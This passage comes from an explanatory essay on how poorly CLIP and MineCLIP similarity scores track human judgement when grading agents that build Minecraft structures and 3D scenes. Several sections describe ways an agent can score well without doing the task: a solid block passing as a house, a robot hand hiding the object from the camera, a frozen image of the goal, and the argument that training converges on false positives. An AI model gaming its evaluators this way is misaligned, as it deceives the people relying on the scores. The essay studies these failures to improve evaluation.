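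The other published correlations are lower. *DB-3DME* (2026), a benchmark of 3D objects that people rated on a three-point scale, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.228 between CLIP similarity and ratings of prompt adherence, and 0.074 between CLIP similarity and ratings of geometry quality. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) compares CLIP's scores for illustrations of simplified texts with experts' ratings of how well image and text match, and finds a Pearson correlation of 0.133. The correlation rises to 0.173 after adjusting for how strictly each expert rated. For individual experts, it ranges from 0.133 to 0.251.

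*Video Perception Models for 3D Scene Synthesis* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to judging what an agent has built. Three systems furnished virtual living rooms, bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens from 100 text prompts. Thirty graduate students rated the rooms from 1 to 3 on how well they followed the prompt, on whether the layout made sense, and overall. Kendall's tau between the human ratings and CLIP similarity was 0.06.

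To compare these results, one can convert each correlation into the share of pairs that CLIP would put in the same order as people. For Kendall's tau this is (1 + τ)/2 if there are no ties. For Pearson's r it is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

if both sets of scores follow bell curves. Ratings on a three-point scale violate both assumptions, so the percentages below are rough.

| Work | What people rated | Correlation with CLIP similarity | Pairs in the same order (calculated) |
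|---|---|---|---|
| Asperti and colleagues | Paintings, adherence to the prompt | 0.38 to 0.44 (type not stated, treated as Pearson) | 62 to 64% |
| *DB-3DME* | 3D objects, adherence to the prompt | 0.23 (Pearson) | 57% |
| *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* | Illustrations, match with the text | 0.13 (Pearson) | 54% |
| Huang and colleagues | Furnished rooms | 0.06 (Kendall) | 53% |
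| *DB-3DME* | 3D objects, geometry | 0.07 (Pearson) | 52% |

Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement on pairs. A correlation of 0.7, like that between people in the painting survey, corresponds to about 75 percent agreement. *Code4Scene* (2026), a benchmark of 3D scenes built by coding agents, measured this directly and found that annotators preferred the same scene in a pair 81 percent of the time.

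Some of these low correlations are unsurprising. The text does not describe geometry, so a measure of similarity to the text is unlikely to track it. Some of the illustrated texts also contain facts that a picture can hardly show, such as a footballer's date of birth.

CLIP also had less information than the students in Huang and colleagues' study. It received a single picture of each room from above, while the students also watched a video that turned through 360 degrees. Huang and colleagues suspect that views from above are rare in CLIP's training data and hide important details. But the camera angle can't fully explain CLIP's result, because GPT-4o reached a tau of 0.27 from the same pictures. With a series of views from inside the room, GPT-4o reached 0.39, which still means it put only about 70 percent of pairs in the same order as people did.

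### Ranking whole systems

Average scores over many scenes can be informative even when individual scores are not, because random errors partly cancel out. Li and colleagues compared their scene generator, SceneAgent, with five others on 69 prompts, running each system three times per prompt. Fifty-one people made 1,860 choices between a SceneAgent scene and another system's scene for the same prompt. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

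| System | Average CLIP similarity | People's preference for SceneAgent over it |
|---|---|---|
| SceneAgent | 0.216 | – |
| ImperativeScene | 0.214 | 78.2% |
| Reason-3D | 0.196 | 81.2% |
| SceneWeaver | 0.193 | 82.7% |
| AutoUE | 0.188 | 89.4% |
| Holodeck | 0.185 | 85.2% |

CLIP similarity ranks the systems in almost the same order as human judges do. SceneAgent comes first in both rankings, and systems with lower average similarity generally do worse against it in the human comparisons. Only AutoUE and Holodeck are swapped. This is probably the best recent result for CLIP similarity as a measure of built scenes. However, the human ranking is indirect, because the judges compared the other five systems only with SceneAgent and not with one another.

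The size of the differences is much less informative. SceneAgent leads ImperativeScene by 0.002 in CLIP similarity and Holodeck by 0.031, about 15 times as much, yet people preferred it to both by fairly similar margins. SceneAgent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.034. If that is the spread across the 69 prompts, its average has a standard error of about 0.004, twice its lead over ImperativeScene. The two systems look equal on CLIP similarity alone, but people clearly preferred SceneAgent.

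Averaging also did less well in Huang and colleagues' study. Their own system had the highest average similarity, 29.98 (cosine multiplied by 100), and people liked its rooms best. Architect scored almost the same, 29.95, but people gave it the lowest overall rating of the three systems. Li and colleagues averaged over several views and showed people the same views, which may be why CLIP did better in their study. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't correct for something the chosen view hides from CLIP in every scene.

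*HDSL* (2026), which presents a system for generating and editing indoor scenes, treats CLIP similarity as a proxy and reports it alongside human preferences and geometric measurements. Average CLIP similarity can show that one system is much worse than another, given enough scenes and suitable views, but choosing between two good systems requires something like those human preferences.

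## Which outcomes can a screenshot or a short clip not show?

Anyone who looks at the painting with one knight can see that the second is missing, so a better model than CLIP could catch the mistake. Other failures don't show in the picture. A screenshot of a house from outside doesn't show whether there is a room inside, so no model can work this out from the screenshot alone.

### Two buildings with the same facade

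Minecraft stores the position of every block, creature and item in the world. This record is the game state. To draw the screen, the game computes an image from the state and the position of the camera. If s stands for the state, camera included, and O(s) for the image, a similarity score has the form

score(s) = f(O(s), instruction)

where f consists of CLIP's two encoders and the cosine between their outputs. The state affects the score only through the image, and the image leaves most of the state out, so many different states produce the same one. If O(s₁) = O(s₂), then f receives the same input both times and returns the same score. Now suppose that s₁ fulfils the instruction and s₂ doesn't. No threshold can pass one and fail the other, and no ranking can put s₁ above s₂.

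For example, two agents receive the instruction "build a house". One builds a windowless stone house 7 blocks wide, 7 deep and 5 high, with a closed door. Its walls, floor and roof are one block thick, which leaves a room of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 blocks of air. The other agent builds a solid stone block of the same size and puts the same door on the front. The first building takes about 170 blocks and the second about 245, but they look the same from every position outside. Their similarity scores are therefore equal, although nobody can enter the second building. The agents in *Creative Agents* did sometimes build solid houses.

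The argument holds whether the function f is CLIP, MineCLIP, a vision-language model or a person. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that people trained to grasp an object by choosing the better of two short videos. The robot instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI kept the same judges and solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which gave them the information they needed to estimate depth.

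Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mathematically model human judges who see an observation but not the full state behind it. The judge has a belief about which states could have produced the observation, and values the observation at the average value of those states, weighted by that belief. Suppose a house and a solid block have the same facade, and a judge believes that 90 percent of buildings with this facade have a room inside. If the judge values a real house at 1 and a solid block at 0, they will value both buildings at 0.9, overestimating the solid block by 0.9 and underestimating the house by 0.1.

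A judge who sees only a building's facade may reasonably believe that there is a room behind it. If 90 percent of such buildings have a room, a judge who always answers "success" is right 90 percent of the time, and no judge can do better from this image. In general, if a share q of the attempts behind an image are successes, the best possible accuracy on that image is the larger of q and 1 − q. The share depends on who is building. Human players rarely fill in their houses and leave no room inside, so a facade is good evidence that a person has built a house. If an agent fills in half of its houses, the best possible accuracy from the same facade is 50 percent.

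Lang and colleagues point out that a judge who knew exactly how an agent behaves and how its world works could estimate the agent's average performance without any observations, though they call this case unrealistic. Even then, the judge would not know whether the agent succeeded on a particular attempt.

Different images can remove this limit. One frame from inside the building would distinguish the house from the solid block. The organisers of the BASALT competition addressed the problem in their instructions. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 edition, where they told players to finish the house-building task with a tour that shows all the walls and the roof. This works if the agent gives the tour, but otherwise the judges see only what it happened to look at.

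### Interiors, working parts and inventories

How much the hidden part matters depends on the instruction. For "find an ocean", a good view of the water shows nearly everything a judge needs. For MineDojo's "build a haunted house with zombie inside", a picture of the outside doesn't show the zombie, which is part of the request. Abstract instructions often fall between these two. "Build a sandstone palace" doesn't mention rooms, but most people would expect a palace to have some.

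A picture also can't show whether something works. Another MineDojo task is to "make an automated mining machine". A machine with one misplaced part may look finished but fail when someone switches it on. A judge would need footage of the machine running, preferably with the stone it has mined.

Many of the game's simpler goals concern what the player is carrying. MineDojo's simulator gives an agent the screen's pixels and, separately, a list of the name, quantity and condition of the items in 36 inventory slots. Code can check that list for a gold pickaxe, but MineCLIP receives only the pixels. In ordinary play, the bottom of the screen shows nine of the slots, so a pickaxe in one of the other 27 is invisible until the player opens the inventory.

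### Who did it, and in what order?

A screenshot of a house in a Minecraft village can't show whether the agent built it or walked up to an existing one. Minecraft worlds already contain villages when the agent starts, and the BASALT house-building instruction, quoted in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021), asks for a new house "in the style of the village" that does not harm the village. An agent that respects the style builds a house much like its neighbours. The screenshot also can't show whether the agent took the stone from another house out of view. Pictures of the same places taken before the attempt would help answer both questions.

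A record of the agent's actions can also show what the agent caused. In BASALT's waterfall task, team voggite, which came third in 2022, used the emptying of the water bucket as the signal for its agent to climb down the mountain for the scenic picture. A record of that action is evidence that the agent made a waterfall, whereas the final picture could show a natural one.

Short clips contain some information about the order of events, but MineCLIP's averaging variant discards that information, so it can't distinguish opening a door from closing one. The attention variant can, but only if the change happens within its 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play.

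Most building takes much longer than a short clip. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) had a Minecraft agent collect dirt for 1,500 steps and then build a tower with it for another 1,500. Each stage lasted 75 seconds, so almost every 16-frame clip falls entirely within one stage. To check the order of the stages, an evaluator has to compare scores from different parts of the attempt. The average score and the highest score can't show the order, because both stay the same when the clips are shuffled.

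### Outcomes that have to last

In BASALT's cave task, the agent must search for a cave and end the attempt while inside one. Having been in a cave earlier isn't enough. The table below gives invented similarity scores for five clips from each of three agents attempting this task.

| What the agent does | Scores in order | Highest | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs through a cave and leaves | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
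| Finds a cave and stops there | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| Starts in a cave and leaves | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.1 |

Only the second agent did what the instruction asked. The highest score ranks the first agent above the others, and the average doesn't distinguish the second from the third. The last score gives the right answer here, but it would fail on "look at the sky", where an agent may succeed early and then look at something else. Before choosing how to combine the scores, an evaluator therefore has to know whether the instruction asks for an event or a lasting state, which the wording doesn't always make clear.

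Judges that receive individual frames can also miss brief events. AutoEval's GPT-4o judge gets one frame every 1.5 seconds, so an event shorter than that can fall between two frames.

### How STEVE-1's makers graded their agent

Lifshitz and colleagues used MineCLIP for some of their evaluation of STEVE-1, a Minecraft agent built from VPT. They computed the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the goal and every 16-frame clip of an attempt. The smallest distance became the attempt's grade, so only the clip closest to the goal counted. This was meant to measure how far the agent had completed the task "at all" during the attempt.

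That is a sensible choice for brief actions, which are mostly what STEVE-1 performs, but it means that one passing resemblance is enough. In the tests with game-state counts, each attempt lasted 3,000 steps, or two and a half minutes, enough for 187 non-overlapping clips. If each clip independently had a 1 percent chance of resembling the goal by accident, about 85 percent of attempts would contain at least one that did. Longer attempts would produce more of these accidents, even if the agent were no better at the task.

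The main MineCLIP test used 11 tasks: digging, getting dirt, looking at the sky, breaking leaves, chopping a tree, collecting seeds, breaking a flower, exploring, swimming, going underwater and opening the inventory. The researchers gave the agent each goal as a short video clip of the task and measured how close its attempts came to all 11 goals, which produced an 11-by-11 matrix of distances. An ideal agent would come closest to each goal when given that goal.

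In nine of the 11 rows of STEVE-1's matrix, the agent looked most like it was doing a task when it had been told to do that task. In the other two, digging was mixed up with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater. This is understandable, because a short clip of someone digging in soil looks much the same whether the player wants a hole or the dirt. The matrix alone can't show whether the agent did the wrong thing or MineCLIP failed to distinguish the right thing from something similar. A good row also doesn't prove success, because the agent could look most like a swimmer when told to swim even if it only waded.

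Lifshitz and colleagues also reviewed the same videos by hand to check that MineCLIP's scores matched human judgment. By their count, the agent did best with the appropriate goal on all but three tasks. The exceptions were that it broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater. Only the last matches an exception in the MineCLIP matrix. If the hand labels are right, the matrix omits two real problems and includes a false one, between digging and dirt. The researchers warn that their labels are subjective, so I'd treat this as partial agreement between two imperfect measures.

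### The same embeddings steer the agent and grade it

STEVE-1 receives its goals as MineCLIP embeddings. During training, each goal was the embedding of a clip from up to ten seconds later in the same recording, so the agent learned which actions lead to footage with a given embedding. When a person types an instruction, another network converts the instruction's MineCLIP embedding into a video embedding, which becomes the goal. The MineCLIP grade measures how close the embedding of the agent's footage is to the goal embedding.

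A mistake is hard to detect when MineCLIP gives nearly the same embedding to the right outcome and a wrong one. The agent's goal then doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes, and both receive nearly the same grade.

A similar problem arose when the researchers prepared the training data by using MineCLIP to search recorded play for the clips that best matched each written instruction. Many of the clips showed a player hitting a block without breaking it. When the agent received a clip like this as its goal, it avoided breaking blocks. The agent was probably imitating the clip faithfully, and its MineCLIP distance could have been small, but a person who wants wood needs the block to break. The researchers fixed the data by taking each clip eight steps (0.4 seconds) later, which made the agent much more likely to finish breaking blocks.

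Measurements from the game state can capture outcomes that a screenshot or short clip can't show. Lifshitz and colleagues measured four quantities this way, without using MineCLIP: the most dirt, wood and seeds that the agent held at any time, and the farthest it got from its starting point. With a suitable written instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 4.9 times as much wood and 22 times as many seeds as a VPT agent without instructions, and travelled 4.3 times as far.

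The counts also differ between two instructions that are hard to tell apart in the MineCLIP matrix. The agent collected an average of 9.2 blocks of dirt (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 12.7) when told to "get dirt", and 3.9 (2.8 to 5.0) when told to "dig as far as possible". The comparison with the matrix is loose, because these goals were given as text and those in the matrix were video clips. Still, the inventory shows a difference that is hard to see in a 0.8-second clip of digging.

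Game-state counts need careful design too. Because they record the maximum, an agent that collects 20 blocks of dirt and throws them all away still gets credit for 20. But the game state also contains the final number, so a programmer who cares about that can check it instead. Lifshitz and colleagues used MineCLIP for tasks where writing such a check wasn't practical.

### A frozen picture of the goal

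In *EgoForge*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that generates a first-person video of someone carrying out an instruction, such as to pour coffee, from a photograph and the instruction. They train it with rewards for reaching the goal, keeping the surroundings consistent, showing a plausible sequence of events and producing a clear image. To test whether a video could earn a high reward without showing the task, they repeated the picture of the finished result for the length of a clip, so that the outcome was visible from the start and nobody did anything.

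| Measure | Frozen picture |
|---|---|
| Visual alignment with the target picture | 0.82 |
| Consistency with the original surroundings | 0.30 |
| Temporal causality | 0.21 |
| Combined reward | 0.44 |

The median combined reward for the system's generated videos was 0.68, so the trick didn't pay off.

The 0.82 comes from GPT-5.5, a vision-language model instructed to compare the end of the video with the target picture and give a score from 0 to 1. It is not a CLIP similarity, and an image encoder would have given two identical pictures a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Shen and colleagues do use CLIP elsewhere, to measure how well video frames match a text, but they don't report that figure for the frozen video. It would probably have been high, since every frame shows the finished result.

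GPT-5.5 caught the trick because it received the starting picture and frames from the whole video as well as the final frame. It was also instructed to check whether each change had a visible cause. In Minecraft, the equivalent trick would be to stand still in front of a house that was already there. A similarity score for "build a house" has no separate part that would drop if an agent did this.

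This test covered only one shortcut. The paper defines temporal causality and consistency on scales from 0 to 2 but doesn't state whether it rescaled the scores of 0.21 and 0.30, which are low either way. The combined reward is less reassuring, because a video in which nothing happens still earned about two thirds as much as the median generated video.

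## Why does CLIP respond to what is in the picture more than to what was asked?

A similarity score can also be wrong when the picture shows everything needed to judge the result. Suppose an agent is told to build a fence around a cow but only places three pieces of fence in a row next to the cow. Anyone can see from the screenshot that the cow is free to leave. But the screenshot contains a cow and a fence, which may be enough for a high similarity to the instruction.

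CLIP's training did little to make it represent how the things in a picture relate to one another. Games add to the difficulty because their graphics look unlike most captioned photographs. Abstract instructions are also difficult because they often describe what a result is for, while captions mostly describe what is visible.

### Why matching captions seldom requires grammar

During training, CLIP had to pick each picture's caption out of a batch of 32,768. If the right caption is "a cow beside a fence", the others might be about wedding cakes, car parts and football matches. A model that registers only "cow" and "fence" will nearly always pick correctly. The word "beside" matters only if the batch also contains a caption like "a fence around the cow", and word order matters only if it contains both "a white cow and a brown fence" and "a brown cow and a white fence". CLIP also gets little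 practice with counts and negation, because two captions in a batch will rarely differ only in the number of cows, and captions seldom mention what isn't in a picture.

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how little a model gains from connecting each property to the right object, which researchers call binding. Lo's theorem compares a scorer that binds with a version of it that ignores which property belongs to which object. If training uses one wrong caption per picture, binding lowers the loss by at most

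(π + π′) log 2 + e^−(Δ − 2R)

Here π is the share of wrong captions made by swapping the properties in the right caption, and π′ is the chance that another picture's caption uses the same words. Δ is the smallest margin by which the scorer rejects captions with different words, and R is the largest difference between its scores for captions with the same words. When unrelated captions are easy to reject, the last term is very small.

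Guessing between two captions gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If one wrong caption in a million is a swap, binding can reduce that loss by about a millionth. This figure isn't exact for CLIP, which compares each picture with 32,767 wrong captions instead of one, but swapped captions are very rare on the web. Binding still lowers the loss slightly, and Lo notes that an ideal model with unlimited capacity would learn it.

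### What the tests found

Two benchmarks from 2022 drew attention to the problem. Each Winoground example has two pictures and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. In ARO, a model must choose between a picture's real caption and an altered one, for example with two properties swapped. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that CLIP chose correctly on 63 percent of ARO's questions about properties and 63 percent of those about relations, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

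Even the 63 percent may overstate CLIP's ability. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) cites later findings that ARO's wrong captions contain artifacts that give them away, and that simple rules that ignore the picture score about as well as CLIP on most benchmarks of this kind.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, ran CLIP on a wider set of tests. These are the results for ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that researchers often use:

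| Test | What the model must tell apart | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind | Which shape has which colour | 22.2% | 25% |
| What's Up | Where one object is relative to another | 31.9% | 25% |
| COCO, one and two objects | Where objects are | 47.0% | 50% |
| NegBench, COCO pictures | Captions with and without negation | 39.2% | 25% |

CLIP did somewhat better than chance on negation but was still wrong most of the time. Kang and colleagues mention that search engines built on CLIP return yellow coats for "not a yellow coat". Instructions for game agents also contain negations, like the BASALT request to build a house without harming the village.

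Newer models of the same type have not solved this. *CompoSET* (2026) makes a single edit to a scene and its caption and reports a group score, which in Winoground requires choosing the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. Random scores would pass that test about 17 percent of the time. SigLIP 2, a more recent relative of CLIP, scored 14.6 percent with short captions and 12.4 percent with long ones, and a CLIP model trained on a larger public dataset scored 9.1 and 6.5 percent. A model can score below chance when it rates the same caption higher for both pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a vision-language model, scored 42.5 percent, but two smaller vision-language models did no better than SigLIP 2. *CompoSET* also finds that models can often detect a property in a scene even when they can't connect it to the right object.

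CLIP similarity also fails to penalize wrong counts and positions in 3D generation, where the output is closer to something an agent might build. *LucidDreaming* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2023) uses a language model to plan a box for each object in a prompt before generating the scene. Without this step, three existing generators often left out objects, fused them together or put them in the wrong place. Adding it raised human ratings of how well the scenes matched their prompts from 42–44 out of 100 to 62–70, but the average CLIP score (cosine multiplied by 100) barely changed, from 28.12 to 28.13.

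Human ratings rose by more than 20 points, but CLIP's average barely changed. The test may not have used the same prompts for both measures, and Wang and colleagues were evaluating their own method. In one of their examples, the generator without the planning step produced a cluster of apples instead of the arrangement the prompt asked for, but its CLIP score was comparable because apples were in the picture. CLIP similarity also failed to reflect the missing second knight in Asperti and colleagues' painting survey.

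### Is the information missing, or does the comparison lose it?

CLIP could give both fences the same score because its embeddings don't record the arrangement, or because the cosine doesn't use what they record. The following made-up embeddings illustrate the second possibility. The first two numbers stand for the cow and the fence. The image encoder records the arrangement in the third number, and the text encoder records it in the fourth.

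| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Picture of a cow inside a closed fence | (2, 2, 1, 0) |
| Picture of a cow next to a fence | (2, 2, −1, 0) |
| "a fence around the cow" | (2, 2, 0, 1) |
| "a cow beside a fence" | (2, 2, 0, −1) |

Each vector has length 3, and each picture has a dot product of 8 with each text, so all four cosines are 8/9, or 0.89. Listing "a cow beside a fence" as a competing text wouldn't help, because each text would get a probability of one half for both pictures. Yet the two pictures have different embeddings, and so do the two texts. Moving the fourth number of each text embedding into third place would give "a fence around the cow" a cosine of 1 with the closed fence and 0.78 with the open one.

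Koishigarina and colleagues found something very similar for colours and other properties. They trained linear classifiers (probes) to identify a given object's property from an embedding, and tested them on combinations that were not in the training set. On pictures of simple coloured shapes, the probes were right 96 percent of the time with image embeddings and 100 percent with text embeddings. Using CLIP's cosine similarity to choose between the right caption and a swapped one gave the right answer only 58 percent of the time. Multiplying the text embeddings by a single learned matrix raised this to 95 percent, with both encoders unchanged.

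The image result is more convincing than the text result. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a text encoder to ignore binding, and a probe on it still reached 85 percent accuracy, whereas a probe on the equivalent image encoder reached only 66 percent. The image probes also became less accurate as the number of objects increased, from about 90 percent with two objects to about 60 percent with many.

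For left and right, the answer depends on the picture. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten encoders on clean photographs of two objects. Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right, so they subtracted the mirrored photograph's embedding from the original's:

z⁻ = ½ [z(picture) − z(mirrored picture)]

The remaining part of the embedding changes sign when the image is mirrored. A probe could use this part to tell left from right 77 to 99 percent of the time, but captions scored by cosine did no better than chance. The researchers then searched a million captions for a pair that would work. They found one for only a single encoder, and that pair was right about 68 percent of the time. Rewording an instruction is therefore unlikely to fix this problem.

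The probe also failed on more cluttered photographs. On the object pairs that appeared most often, it was right 48 to 54 percent of the time. The information was available earlier in the process, when the image encoder computes a grid of features for small patches of the picture. A measure based on that grid was right 72 to 75 percent of the time. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that CLIP keeps only one vector for the whole picture and discards the separate patches. A typical Minecraft screenshot, with its terrain, trees and animals, is probably closer to the cluttered photographs than to the clean ones, though neither group of researchers tested game footage.

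*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) also finds only a weak signal in CLIP for which object is where, much weaker than the signal for the relation word itself. Even this may overstate what CLIP encodes, since the correct order is usually the plausible one. A model can choose "the cup is on the table" over "the table is on the cup" without representing word order.

Kang and colleagues go further and argue that no space of this kind can get these things right while also representing basic picture content. They derive that the embedding of a picture with two objects must point along the sum of the two objects' embeddings, and that a property adds a small step in its own direction. The embedding of a red car and a blue dog is then roughly

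car + red + dog + blue

and a blue car and a red dog have the same sum. If this were exactly true of CLIP, no probe could tell the two pictures apart, but Koishigarina and colleagues' probes could. Lo, using a separate formulation of the requirements, proves that some assignment of vectors does satisfy them. An encoder doesn't have to add its objects up in this way.

Experiments support Lo's conclusion. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) trained small models of the same type on artificial scenes. The models learned to bind properties to objects they had not encountered when the training data contained enough combinations. CLIP's mapping is so irregular that it amounts to memorising combinations. The weakness therefore comes more from what CLIP learned than from the use of a single vector. But long instructions may remain hard even for a better model. Lo shows that in one idealised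 family of encodings, swapping two of k parts changes the cosine by 2/k, which is 1 for two parts and 0.2 for ten.

### Pictures that look unlike photographs

All of these failures can occur with ordinary photographs. Game graphics may differ more from CLIP's training data, but the evidence on them is mixed.

The most favourable result comes from MiniGrid, a simple game whose rooms, keys and doors look like coloured shapes on a grid. *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Karkus and colleagues, 2022) compared one MiniGrid picture with pairs of descriptions. The percentages are softmax probabilities.

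| What differs between the descriptions | Accurate description | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Blue squares or green squares | 79.25% | 19.73% |
| Two blue squares or three | 62.11% | 37.67% |
| A circle and a dash in the yellow squares, or two circles | 87.21% | 12.76% |
| Key at the top left, or no position given | 56.74% | 42.82% |

CLIP gave the accurate description a higher score each time, even for the count. The differences in cosine similarity are small. If the researchers used CLIP's usual scale factor of 100, the two probabilities for the count correspond to cosines only 0.005 apart. Gupta and colleagues take the last row as evidence of spatial understanding, but the alternative description in that row is less specific, not wrong. A fairer test would have used a description that put the key in the wrong corner. With only one picture, any of these results could be due to chance.

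Gupta and colleagues also found that CLIP did not connect a square with a door, or a square containing a small circle with an unlocked door. An instruction such as "open the door" depends on these MiniGrid conventions, which a caption from the web is unlikely to explain. But the image embeddings were useful without any text. When the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching views whose embeddings differed from the previous ones, it explored better in six of nine tasks than it did with an established method. CLIP's image encoder can evidently distinguish unfamiliar pictures that CLIP can't match to the right words.

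CLIP did worse on pixel-art maps like those in old role-playing games. In *The Five-Dollar Model*, Merino, Negri and colleagues (2023) wanted to use CLIP to grade their image generator, so they first checked whether CLIP could tell real pictures from random ones. They paired each caption with the picture it described and with a picture made of random tiles or pixels. The scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 2.5.

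| Pictures | Real | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Game maps | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| Character sprites | 0.803 | 0.638 |
| Emojis | 0.800 | 0.705 |

CLIP clearly separated real sprites and emojis from noise, so it can recognize at least some low-resolution game art. Maps differ from these images because they consist of ready-made tiles. Merino and colleagues suspect that random maps scored well because each tile already shows something, such as a tree or a door. A random map can contain the trees, water and house that a caption mentions, but in a meaningless arrangement. If so, this is the same as the fence problem. The random maps' scores also undermine the generator's score of 0.758 on new map captions, which is as consistent with random maps as with the real maps Merino and colleagues compare it to.

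Minecraft is built from ready-made blocks, but some of its scenery resembles the real thing, such as the oceans that off-the-shelf CLIP recognised in MineDojo's tests. Other researchers found that realistic textures made CLIP's reward more useful in a simple simulated driving task. In Minecraft, an agent trained on off-the-shelf CLIP's reward never learned to dig a hole.

Tangrams are an extreme case. They are black silhouettes made from the same seven pieces, and people describe them by what they resemble. In *TRACE*, Bingham (2026) took 991 descriptions that players had given each other in a guessing game and had models pick the right silhouette out of 12 for each one.

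| Who or what chose | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | about 77% |
| SigLIP, large | 39.46% |
| CLIP, larger version | 26.24% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 17.76% |
| Guessing | 8.33% |

Adding a phrase like "a black tangram silhouette of" to the descriptions lowered the smaller CLIP's accuracy to 12.41 percent. Merino and colleagues added similar phrases because CLIP did poorly without them, but Bingham's result shows that naming a picture's style doesn't always help. SigLIP's much better result suggests that the training method or data matters a lot, although Bingham's experiment can't separate the possible causes.

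The silhouettes are only part of the reason for the low scores. Players also wrote things like "spy guy walking with a flag", which is not how people usually caption a picture of black polygons. On a larger set of 1,013 tangrams, both versions of CLIP tended to do worse the more people disagreed about what to call a shape. The correlation was weak (−0.14 for the smaller version and −0.26 for the larger), but it fits the idea that CLIP does best when a picture has one obvious description.

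### Words for purposes, and results that look typical

Abstract instructions often have no single obvious picture. "Cosy" and "defensible", for example, describe how a building serves the people in it. A caption writer may call a room cosy because it has a fireplace and warm light, so CLIP can learn to associate the word with those things. An agent could then score highly by putting a fireplace in a huge, draughty hall. The tangram results are the nearest evidence, but they concern metaphors rather than purposes, so what follows is mostly reasoning from how CLIP works.

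Concrete words are easier for CLIP to match than abstract instructions. *SpaceVLM* (2025) describes CLIP's embeddings of images of one concept, such as dogs, as a compact cluster. If that cluster is far enough from the others, a single similarity threshold can separate dogs from everything else. The valid results of an abstract instruction may be much more spread out. A defensible base, for example, could be a walled fort, a house in the middle of a lake, a room on top of a tall pillar or an underground bunker.

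One text embedding can't be close to all of them. Suppose there are n valid results, and the embeddings of any two have a cosine of ρ. The highest cosine that one text can have with all of them at once is

√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

For 100 results that look much alike (ρ = 0.9), the limit is 0.95. For 100 more varied results (ρ = 0.5), it is 0.71. Hessel and colleagues found that real cosines between images and texts are much lower, but the same limit applies. The more varied the valid results are, the less room there is for all of them to score above the failures.

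Training also tends to favour typical results. The average cosine between a text t and the pictures v₁ to vₙ that people caption with it is

(1/n) Σᵢ cos(t, vᵢ) = t · v̄

where all vectors have length one before averaging and v̄ is the average of the picture embeddings. This is highest when t points in the same direction as v̄, towards the average picture. The full loss also pushes t away from other pictures, so the result is not exactly the average, but a picture that looks like many others with the same caption should usually have an advantage.

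A picture that looks like an average of valid results may not show a valid result itself. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, which stand for walls, water and height. The walled fort is (1, 0, 0), the lake house (0, 1, 0) and the room on a pillar (0, 0, 1). A text equally close to all three has the direction (1, 1, 1) and a cosine of 0.58 with each. Suppose an agent then builds a base with a gap in its low wall, a ditch one block deep and a stubby tower. The embedding of this base is (1, 1, 1), so its cosine with the text is 1. It scores higher than all three defensible bases, although any monster could walk in.

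The problem is worst when success makes a building harder to recognise. If the instruction is "build a hidden base", a perfect result looks like an ordinary hillside, and CLIP would probably give a higher score to a base with its entrance in plain view. Similarly, an original palace would probably score lower than a conventional one, even if people preferred it.

Sketches provide some direct evidence that a recognisable part can outweigh the quality of the whole. *4-Doodle* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws 3D sketches from text. A drawing of only half a fish had a CLIP similarity of 0.3000, while a more refined drawing of a fish had 0.2847. Adding strokes allowed finer detail but didn't reliably raise the score, which rose from 0.3009 with 16 strokes to 0.3288 with 32, then fell to 0.3123 with 64. An eagle drawn from the side matched "a front view" (0.3053)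 better than the correct "a left view" (0.2950).

Chen and colleagues conclude that CLIP gives too much weight to local features. Their examples are single drawings chosen to illustrate a problem, and the two fish differ in score by only 0.015, so the drawings don't establish how often the problem occurs. But they do show that an incomplete result can score higher than a better one when nothing is hidden from view. A half-built palace with one impressive tower could outscore a better palace in the same way.

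## What does an agent learn when it is trained to raise the score?

A half-built palace that scores higher than a better one is a problem for grading only if an agent builds it. Training an agent to raise the score makes this much more likely, because the agent repeats whatever scores highest.

Suppose an agent could behave in 1,001 ways, and only one of them fulfils the instruction. The score is high for that one and, by mistake, for ten of the other 1,000. The score is then right for about 99 percent of behaviours picked at random. But if training is equally likely to end at any of the 11 high-scoring behaviours, it ends at a false positive ten times out of 11. The real odds may be worse, because false positives are often easier to find. If the instruction is to build a palace, for example, looking at one takes much less effort than building it.

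### Staring at the target

Fan and colleagues turned MineCLIP's output into a reward called DIRECT, which is the score max(P − 1/N, 0) from the sheep-shearing example. They also tried using the raw probability P as the reward.

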